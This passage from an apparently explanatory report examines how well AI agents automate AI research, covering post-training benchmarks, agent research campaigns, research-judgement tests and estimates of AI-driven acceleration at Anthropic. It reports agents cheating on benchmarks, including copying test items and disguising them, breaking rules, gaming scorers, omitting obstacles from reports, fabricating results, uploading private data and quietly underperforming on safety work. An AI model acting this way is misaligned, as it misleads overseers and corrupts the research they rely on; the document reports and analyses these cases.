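| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The column with examples makes the result look much less impressive. A base model often gives the right answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of this without any training. Opus's models averaged only 5 points more than base models prompted this way, and BFCL accounts for all of the difference. On the other six benchmarks taken together, ten hours of training did slightly worse than adding examples to the prompt.

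The agents beat the professionals in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scores 67%. The comparison is unfair to both sides, though. Google wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas the agent's model only had to do well on one. But the official versions were trained with far more computing power, typically thousands of processor-hours.

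The agents could use any method, and nearly always chose supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after a first round of fine-tuning. The agents spent most of their effort cleaning data and adjusting settings. More time might not have helped much. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and agents given 20 hours often quit before using 10.

### Cheating

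Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the runs and gave any run it flagged the base model's score. Among the agents in the later, larger round of tests, the auditor raised 23 flags for training on test material or using a forbidden model. Opus 4.6 had the best average and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one flagged run, it copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train Qwen3-1.7B, then submitted the official version and said so in a note in its script.

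Some breaches look unintentional. On the website where agents found the BFCL data, the test questions are in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them without noticing that they were test questions. The same agent scored 89% on BFCL, so the reliability of that score depends on the audit. In another run, the agent noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI model. By the seventh hour, after several failures, it did so anyway. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in its working memory by then.

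An agent that cheats on a benchmark wastes ten hours of one processor's time. But in a real laboratory, test questions in the training data would make a new model look better than it is, which could mislead the people deciding whether to release it. So someone has to audit the training data even when agents do all the training, and the audit gets harder as agents get better at hiding what they copied.

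### Newer agents

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within about six months. In the conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scores 27.9%.

*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for more recent models on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 30.8%, compared with 4.5% for the untrained base model and 44.8% for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model and the official version. In March, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap, though that was an average over all four base models.

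The gains are also broader than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol trained a model that scored 75% on school mathematics, against 82% for the official version, and it came within three points of the official version on graduate science and medical advice. Creative writing was the exception, at 14% against 49%. Opus 4.8 scored 37% on creative writing but only 47% on BFCL, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5%. An engineer at the company that made Qwen would have to produce one model that does well on all seven tests, which this benchmark doesn't require.

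Some of the recent progress comes from better scaffolds. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several, including DataMaster, which stores an agent's attempts at preparing data as a tree so that the agent can return to an earlier one.

### Post-training a larger model

Shi and colleagues at Amazon tried something closer to what a company would do. Over several weeks, their agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family for a public contest of logic puzzles, in which the model has to find a hidden rule and apply it. People first prepared a workspace with the base model, the training and scoring code, and a program for constructing data, and checked that everything ran. This starting point scored 0.80 on the contest's leaderboard.

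In each round, eight identical agents each got a copy of the workspace. One reran the original recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored one kind of change, such as a new mixture of data. Another agent then summarised what they had found and checked the leaderboard, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search plan for the next round under rules that people had set. The score rose to 0.82, then 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' model came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

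In the third round, the agents worked on equation puzzles, where the model was weakest, and raised their internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The meta agent then asked instead for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, such as using fewer examples from overrepresented kinds of puzzle. The fourth round produced the best result.

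Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. I'd probably call it good engineering if a person had done it.

But people had already written rules telling the meta agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them, so the system worked out only where the two had diverged and what to do about it.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper calls the leaderboard score "held-out", but the meta agent consulted the leaderboard after every round, so the search was partly fitted to it. The last two gains were one point each, and chance variation between runs had become a problem by the second round. The results also come from a single campaign that nobody has repeated. The human entrants may well have used coding agents too. The same system has also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion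 parameters, but there were no human entries at those sizes to compare them with.

Cost shaped the whole design. The campaign had 28 exploring agents, seven in each of four rounds, so it couldn't have relied on one success in 35 as Karpathy's loop did. In an earlier version that failed, separate data, training and evaluation agents passed work to one another, much like AIBuildAI's specialists. The researchers think that unnoticed variations piled up as the agents built on one another's half-finished work. AIBuildAI's tasks are far cheaper to retry, which may be why specialists worked there.

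### Pretraining

Agents such as Karpathy's already work on pretraining at a small scale. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, released by Bingchen Zhao and others in 2025, tested whether agents could reproduce speed-ups that people had found for training a GPT-2-sized model of about 124 million parameters. Rank and colleagues report that the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speed-up, even with hints. That result is old for this field, and Karpathy's agent has since found improvements that nobody gave it.

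Neither test required a model that anyone would want to use. ZGCM-1 is a more realistic case, but people set the goals and led the design of the architecture.

Large-scale pretraining is hard to learn by trial and error because a laboratory can't afford many runs. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that a training run in their campaign cost a thousand times as much as one on a GPT-2-sized model, even though they did only post-training. Engineers therefore experiment on small models and try to predict which changes will still help at full size. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over to a larger model, but that model was still small compared with commercial ones.

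A convincing test would give an agent a computing cluster, raw text and a budget, then compare its model with one that a human team built from the same resources. Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system designs its own successors.

### Better than its trainer

For AI to keep improving AI, a model has to produce one that is better than itself. The post-training experiments don't test this. GPT-5.6 Sol can turn Qwen3-4B into a decent assistant, but Qwen3-4B couldn't then train other models in GPT-5.6 Sol's place. The Amazon team compared its model with other people's entries, not with the agents that trained it.

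A strong model can improve a weak one by distillation, in which the weak model is trained on the strong one's answers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was doing this when it broke the rule about OpenAI's models. Distillation is useful for making small, cheap models, but it mostly passes on abilities the strong model already has. Reinforcement learning is a more promising way to surpass the strong model, because the model being trained learns from whether its own attempts succeed. Rank and colleagues expect that agents will need distillation, reinforcement learning or entirely new methods to match the official models. So far, agents have mostly used fine-tuning.

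RSI-Dojo more directly targets the skill a self-improving system would need. It generates many post-training tasks and records agents working on them, so that a model can learn post-training from the recordings. If a model trained this way post-trained a better version of itself, and that version did the same, this would be much stronger evidence of a self-improvement loop than a high score on a four-billion-parameter model.

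| Stage | Best result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | About 52 times faster, where a person reaches 4 times in four to eight hours | Working code, correctness checks and the goal |
| Improving small pretraining runs | 20 improvements, which cut a larger model's training time by 11% | The model, the script and the score |
| Building smaller models | Medals in 63.1% of 75 competitions | The task, the data and the measure of success |
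| Post-training a 4-billion-parameter model | 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official version | A pretrained model, the benchmarks, a processor and the rules |
| Post-training a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry | A pretrained model, tested code, a 0.80 baseline and rules for the search |
| Pretraining a model for practical use | Agents ran jobs and fixed failures for ZGCM-1 | The goals, most of the design and the computers |

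## Can AI choose research questions and judge its own results?

In most of the experiments so far, people chose the measure of success before the agent started work. A laboratory also has to decide which problems are worth its computing power, which results to believe and when to drop an approach. Anthropic says that people are still better at all of this, and that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals. Sceptics such as Yang say something similar about judging results, so the two sides largely agree that the gap exists but disagree about whether it will last.

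It is also hard to measure, because evaluators have no known answer to check a model's work against when the question is still open. If the question has already been answered, the answer may be in the model's training data or easy to find online.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why conference acceptance is a weak test of AI-written research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. AI-written papers are also easy to produce, so a developer can submit dozens and announce only the one that was accepted.

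### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic tested smaller decisions using records of how they turned out. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher took what proved to be a detour. Anthropic gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, better 64% of the time.

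Anthropic acknowledges that a person who has just made a mistake is easy to beat. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The judge evidently doesn't pick Claude's answer regardless of quality, but this result makes the 64% much less impressive.

One can combine the two results to see how often researchers would have to go wrong before it made sense to let the model decide. Let $w$ be the share of decisions that resemble the first set, and suppose that all the others resemble the second. The judge would prefer the model half the time if

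$$0.64\,w + 0.20\,(1 - w) = 0.5, \qquad w \approx 0.68$$

So researchers would have to be about to take a detour in about two-thirds of their decisions. This estimate is rough, because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, but Anthropic's researchers presumably go off course less often than that.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, since both models were tested on the same moments. A model that chooses worse than a researcher overall can still give a useful second opinion, though nobody knows at the time whether the researcher should follow it. The test also begins after somebody has decided that the crashing run is worth investigating, so it doesn't measure the choice of problem.

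### Research with a score to beat

Agents do far better when a whole project has a numerical score to improve. The best example is Anthropic's April 2026 project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the human supervisors and teaches a larger model, but some of what it teaches is wrong. The researchers want the larger model to end up better than its teacher.

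They measured this by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's own score, $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and $s$ is the strong model's score after training with the weak supervisor. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a score of about 65%, and a PGR of 0.97 just over 79%.

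Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days working on four promising methods from earlier research and reached 0.23, according to Anthropic's account of the project. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. The Decoder reports that each had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its attempts. After five more days, they reached 0.97.

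The agents worked a total of 800 hours, compared with about 112 for two people working eight hours a day for a week. Some of their advantage therefore came from trying more things, but this is a minor objection because they cost only $22 an hour. A bigger problem is that the models in the experiment had only about 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, and Anthropic says the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size it releases. People also chose the problem and wrote the scorer, which the agents sometimes gamed in ways nobody had foreseen, according to Anthropic's technical post. The post concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't overfit.

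*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, dealt with some of these weaknesses. Agents tried to train a model out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each behaviour, the agents proposed training methods and data meant to improve several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

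The study also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because they could test a method, look at the score and revise it. The human researchers had to submit "one-shot" methods, so they apparently could not do this.

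Another result from the same study is better evidence that the agents didn't need help. The agents did no better when the researchers started them off with the human ideas. This kind of project doesn't seem to be short of expert ideas.

But "well-characterized" is an important qualifier in the title. Somebody had already noticed that models deceive people, decided the problem was worth solving, and built public benchmarks for it. An agent looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described yet would have no benchmark to measure its progress.

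### Research without one

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities that carries out a research project from start to finish. Given a research area, it generates ideas and discards those that are too close to published work. It writes the code for an experiment, explores many variations and keeps the best at each stage. It then plots the results, writes the paper and reviews it.

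The team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked.

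The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three ordinary papers would have been accepted. The team judged that none of its three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. People also picked out the most promising outputs at every stage, and telling good papers from bad ones is a large part of research judgement. Yamada and colleagues correctly point out that the same papers would have existed without this filtering, though among others and at greater total cost. The experiment is from early 2025, so it mainly shows that a system could write a complete and passable paper by then.

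Kirgis and colleagues designed a harder test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but hadn't yet made them public. They gave an agent the central question of one of these papers, and the researchers who had spent months on that question then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and a polished but empty paper was unlikely to fool the graders.

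The test used two papers. One was about the personas a language model can take on and how to control them. The other, about models that make predictions from tables, required a way to detect when incoming data have become different from the training data. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own usage, separate credit for processors, and web access.

The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1.

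The agents began with literature reviews that impressed the graders and hypotheses that resembled the ones the human authors had started with. They debugged rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They didn't get stuck on technical errors, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to.

The agents then gave up on their best ideas too early. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, each on small or artificial data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when it saw some basic positive results from the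 first method. David Africa, who co-wrote the original personas paper, found its choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper itself. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later considered fatal, such as hand-picked examples. But it listed these faults alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were accurate but contained very little. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half of their usage budget unused.

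The agents were quite good at finding faults in their own work but much worse at recognising which faults meant that the whole approach had to be abandoned. When Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' scaffold after some pilot runs, it made the same sort of mistake and rewrote rules based on a single example.

This result has several limitations. It rests on two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had their own answers to defend, and some of them co-wrote the evaluation. The core team says it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to hand in a paper, whereas a person might have reported that six days wasn't enough. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the test left out the company's strongest model.

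Most of these objections would matter more if the scores had been close. The graders criticized the choice of data and the reasoning, and more time or money wouldn't obviously have fixed those problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding real data to work with, but it again produced nothing new. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on hypotheses it then dropped.

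### Reports that nobody has checked

Someone who hands a whole project to an agent will mostly read its report, because reading the logs would take nearly as long as doing the work. The agent therefore has to describe in the report what went wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For example, an agent that can't load a dataset might use a smaller one and not mention it. This is harder to catch than a false claim, because every sentence in the report may be true and the reader has no reason to look further.

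GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has released externally after rating its capabilities for AI self-improvement as "High". OpenAI warns in the card that a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. These accounts could look like ordinary work, pass both automated checks and human review, and distort the research behind later models.

Some earlier models went beyond omission. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules so often in METR's tests that METR couldn't put a reliable figure on its time horizon. In Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the examples of its misbehaviour include making up research results. OpenAI had rerun real coding tasks from its own employees and found that the model did something a user would strongly object to in about one in 400. That is rare for a single task. But if a research project consisted of 400 such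 tasks, and the risk were the same and independent for each, the chance of at least one incident would be

$$1 - 0.99749^{400} \approx 0.63$$

Many of these incidents would have nothing to do with results. Another of the examples is uploading private data to an unapproved service.

Inc. Russia reports that in late August 2026, OpenAI began to get complaints that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing poor work on safety research. The company found in tests that Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in safety-research scenarios, compared with 16% in scenarios about general capabilities. It sometimes cited obstacles that didn't exist or left part of the job undone without saying so. A researcher reading the output could easily have concluded that a safety method had failed when the model had hardly tried it.

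OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage. It suspects that training meant to make the model avoid dangerous requests accidentally rewarded it for avoiding them silently, and it found one grader that gave a higher score to a concealed refusal than to an open one. If that is the explanation, the model learned to report dishonestly from a badly designed grader.

There was less of this in the shadow evaluations. Five times, a subagent (an agent to which the main agent had delegated part of the work) reported false or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check, and caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents hid experiments or made their data look better than it was. If anything, the main agents replaced attractive claims with dull negative ones.

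This is encouraging, but all five errors were of a kind that checking could reveal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing while containing systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if no AI were scheming. The tables paper is a mild example. The agent supplied code to reproduce every result in it, yet the main conclusion didn't follow. An expert who had spent months on the question saw this, but a laboratory with thousands of agents won't have such an expert for every report.

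### Turning judgement into a score

Agents beat experienced researchers when they had a numerical score showing whether each attempt was an improvement, and did badly without one. The natural response is to build an AI reviewer that scores research. If it could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, reinforcement learning could use its scores to train agents, just as it trains them on code. Kirgis and colleagues think this might produce rapid progress. Their AI reviewers repeatedly rejected papers that deserved rejection, but the test included no good papers, so it couldn't show whether the reviewers would accept one.

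Yamada and colleagues tested their Automated Reviewer, which combines five AI reviews into one decision, on papers of both kinds. They compared its decisions with the actual decisions on papers from 2025, which came out too late to be in the model's training data. They took the human figures from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

| Reviewer | Rejected papers that it would accept | Accepted papers that it would reject |
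|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 52% | 17% |
| Second human committee | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, or about 66% for both the Automated Reviewer and the human committee. Yamada and colleagues therefore say that the system performs about as well as people. But it accepts more bad papers and rejects fewer good ones than the committee does, and this difference matters a great deal for training agents. Suppose that agents write 100 papers and 10 of them are good. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the others, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. The human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 others, so 24% would be good. Neither is a reliable guide, and training an agent on the Automated Reviewer's judgments would probably make them less reliable, because the agent would learn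 to write the kind of bad paper that it accepts.

Anthropic's technical post suggests another solution, which draws on the project on weak supervisors. If a weak supervisor can bring out nearly all of a strong model's ability, then people could make a fair number of mistakes in rating research plans and still train a model with better judgement than their own. Anthropic would first need a method that works at full scale, and the April method did not do so cleanly. It would also be hard to tell whether the training had succeeded. In the experiment, researchers could measure the strong model's full ability by training it on correct answers, but nobody has a set of correct answers about which research to do.

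How much this holds AI back depends on how much of AI development is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If Clark is right that most of it is small improvements, many of which a laboratory can score, agents could do much of the work with fairly poor research judgement. People would still have to choose the scores and notice when one no longer measured what they cared about.

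## How much AI speeds up the companies that build it

Agents can now do much of a laboratory's scored work, but that doesn't necessarily mean the laboratory improves its models any faster. Researchers may spend the saved time checking code or waiting for processors. Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it, and acceleration is how many times faster the models improve than in some earlier period. Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model estimate their own uplift at about 12, while outside researchers estimate the company's acceleration at about 2.

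### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The acceleration figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and records of how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment at length.

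The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval reflects only the scatter in the scores and not the chance that the index measures ability poorly.

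The index mostly covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. The agents that wrote poor papers in the shadow evaluations were doing messy tasks. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models are increasingly close to the maximum score on the benchmarks, which could make the estimate too low.

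### How the figure moves with the method

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, the lowest of which would leave little to explain.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a baseline that was too low.

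Adding three recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and whose training runs finished between July and October. They make it harder to argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when the first Mythos model arrived, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. According to thezvi, one could argue this from the public models alone.

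A jump and a faster rate can also occur together. Let $t_0$ be the date of the change. The score then follows

$$y(t) = \begin{cases} a + bt & \text{before } t_0 \\ a + bt + J + c\,(t - t_0) & \text{from } t_0 \end{cases}$$

where $J$ is the size of the jump and $c$ is the increase in the yearly rate. The acceleration is $(b + c)/b$. Someone who fits this curve with $J$ set to zero will tend to mistake part of a real jump for a faster rate. The distinction matters for forecasts, because a jump adds its points once, while a faster rate goes on adding them every year.

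In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the data quite well. This is one reader's quick refit of a handful of points, and its "earlier" period includes several months that METR counts as fast. But it suggests that the public scores alone aren't enough to distinguish a doubling of the rate from a noticeably smaller increase.

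| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay's version with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

All of these figures are above 1, so Anthropic has probably sped up. "Twice as fast" is a fair summary of METR's judgement, but it is a poor basis for any argument that depends on the difference between a 1.5x and a 2x speedup.

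### What made Anthropic faster

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would have kept yearly progress about the same. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster, and METR, which had the company's training records, concluded that faster growth wasn't responsible.

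Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One can apply this to the extra 0.9 in the main estimate:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

If the guess is right, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, and other causes would account for the rest of the acceleration. METR says this attribution is substantially uncertain, and thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

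In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Rodriguez considers the obvious alternative explanations for the acceleration: a hiring spree, a large amount of new data, and a research breakthrough. She says that any of these may have started it, but that they can't explain why it has lasted.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out a problem with that argument after METR published. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast, but in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

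Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models, though mostly in programming and mathematics. OpenAI's faster rate of progress lasted, and nostalgebraist describes progress as roughly linear after each company's change, so a new training method can apparently raise the rate for a long time without help from agents.

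METR and nostalgebraist agree more than it seems about how Anthropic's acceleration started, but they disagree about what sustains it. Nostalgebraist's explanation will look more plausible if the rate stays where it is while Anthropic's internal models become much more capable. If the rate rises with each new model, the increase will be hard to explain without AI's help.

Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through work it does entirely by itself. According to Bot Mutiny, AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could do so soon. A company can therefore double its pace and still depend on researchers throughout, as long as each of them gets more done.

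### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and some findings did.

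Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. His argument is plausible, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

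The public therefore has to decide how far to trust METR. Its researchers don't seem to have found what they hoped for or expected. According to thezvi, the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

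The redacted evidence may not be stronger than the published evidence. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them, so the redacted pages might not settle the argument with nostalgebraist.

### Why 12 times and 1.9 times can both be true

In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model said that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

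People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. An earlier Anthropic system card gave a median self-reported uplift of 2 among heavy users and a mean above 3. In *wunan's Shortform*, wunan quotes these figures but doesn't believe them, citing the METR trial. The trial is old, but it is still good evidence that developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

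In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report on similar grounds, saying that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. An informal Slack poll is not much better as evidence.

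But even if the staff are exactly right, an uplift of 12 is compatible with an acceleration of 1.9. Amdahl's law explains why. Let $s$ be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long it took before, and let $k$ be how many times faster that share becomes. Then

$$\text{total speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

If $k = 12$ and the total is 1.9,

$$s = \frac{1 - 1/1.9}{1 - 1/12} \approx 0.52$$

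AI could make about 52% of the work 12 times faster while the rest went no faster. The rest might include waiting for a training run to finish or deciding what to try next. This calculation is an illustration, not METR's estimate. It treats research as a series of steps that each take a fixed amount of time, but real researchers can do other work while a job is running.

By the same formula, the recent doubling in reported uplift may have mattered very little. With $s$ held at 52%, an uplift of 6 gives a total of about 1.76, and an uplift of 12 gives 1.9. Even infinitely fast AI would bring the total only to about 2.1. Extending AI to more of the work would matter much more. If AI sped up 80% of the work by a factor of 12, the total would be 3.75.

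The two numbers also have different baselines. Staff compared working with AI to working without it, but METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace in 2024 and 2025, when its staff already used some AI. If AI was already making the company 1.2 times as fast in that period, the total speedup compared with no AI would be $1.2 \times 1.9 = 2.28$, and $s$ would rise to about 61%. If only 80% of the recent acceleration comes from AI, as METR guesses, $s$ goes back down, and neither adjustment brings it close to 100%.

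Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift without relying on self-reported productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code per person would imply if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Every economic model Kwa tried gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

A simple model of this kind shows the reasoning. Suppose research output is $C^{0.4} O^{0.6}$, where $C$ is code and $O$ is everything else a researcher does. If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

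$$8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$$

The exponent of 0.4 is only an example. The assumption about quality is the weak point, since Anthropic says the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. If half the merged code was padding, useful code rose only fourfold, and the same model would give about 1.7. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no one else did.

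All this evidence is about one company. At about the same time, Google DeepMind's safety report found no such acceleration at DeepMind. The companies may use AI differently, or DeepMind's survey of 12 people may have missed what a long investigation of the company's records would reveal.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also measures automation directly with its R&D Automation Index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It grades each kind of work from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI does everything autonomously. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and had not reached AL5 in any area measured.

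The word "leads" could easily give the wrong impression, because someone who leads a research group usually has more say than Claude does over what the group works on. A person still sets the goal by writing the prompt, and Claude chooses the method and most of the next steps.

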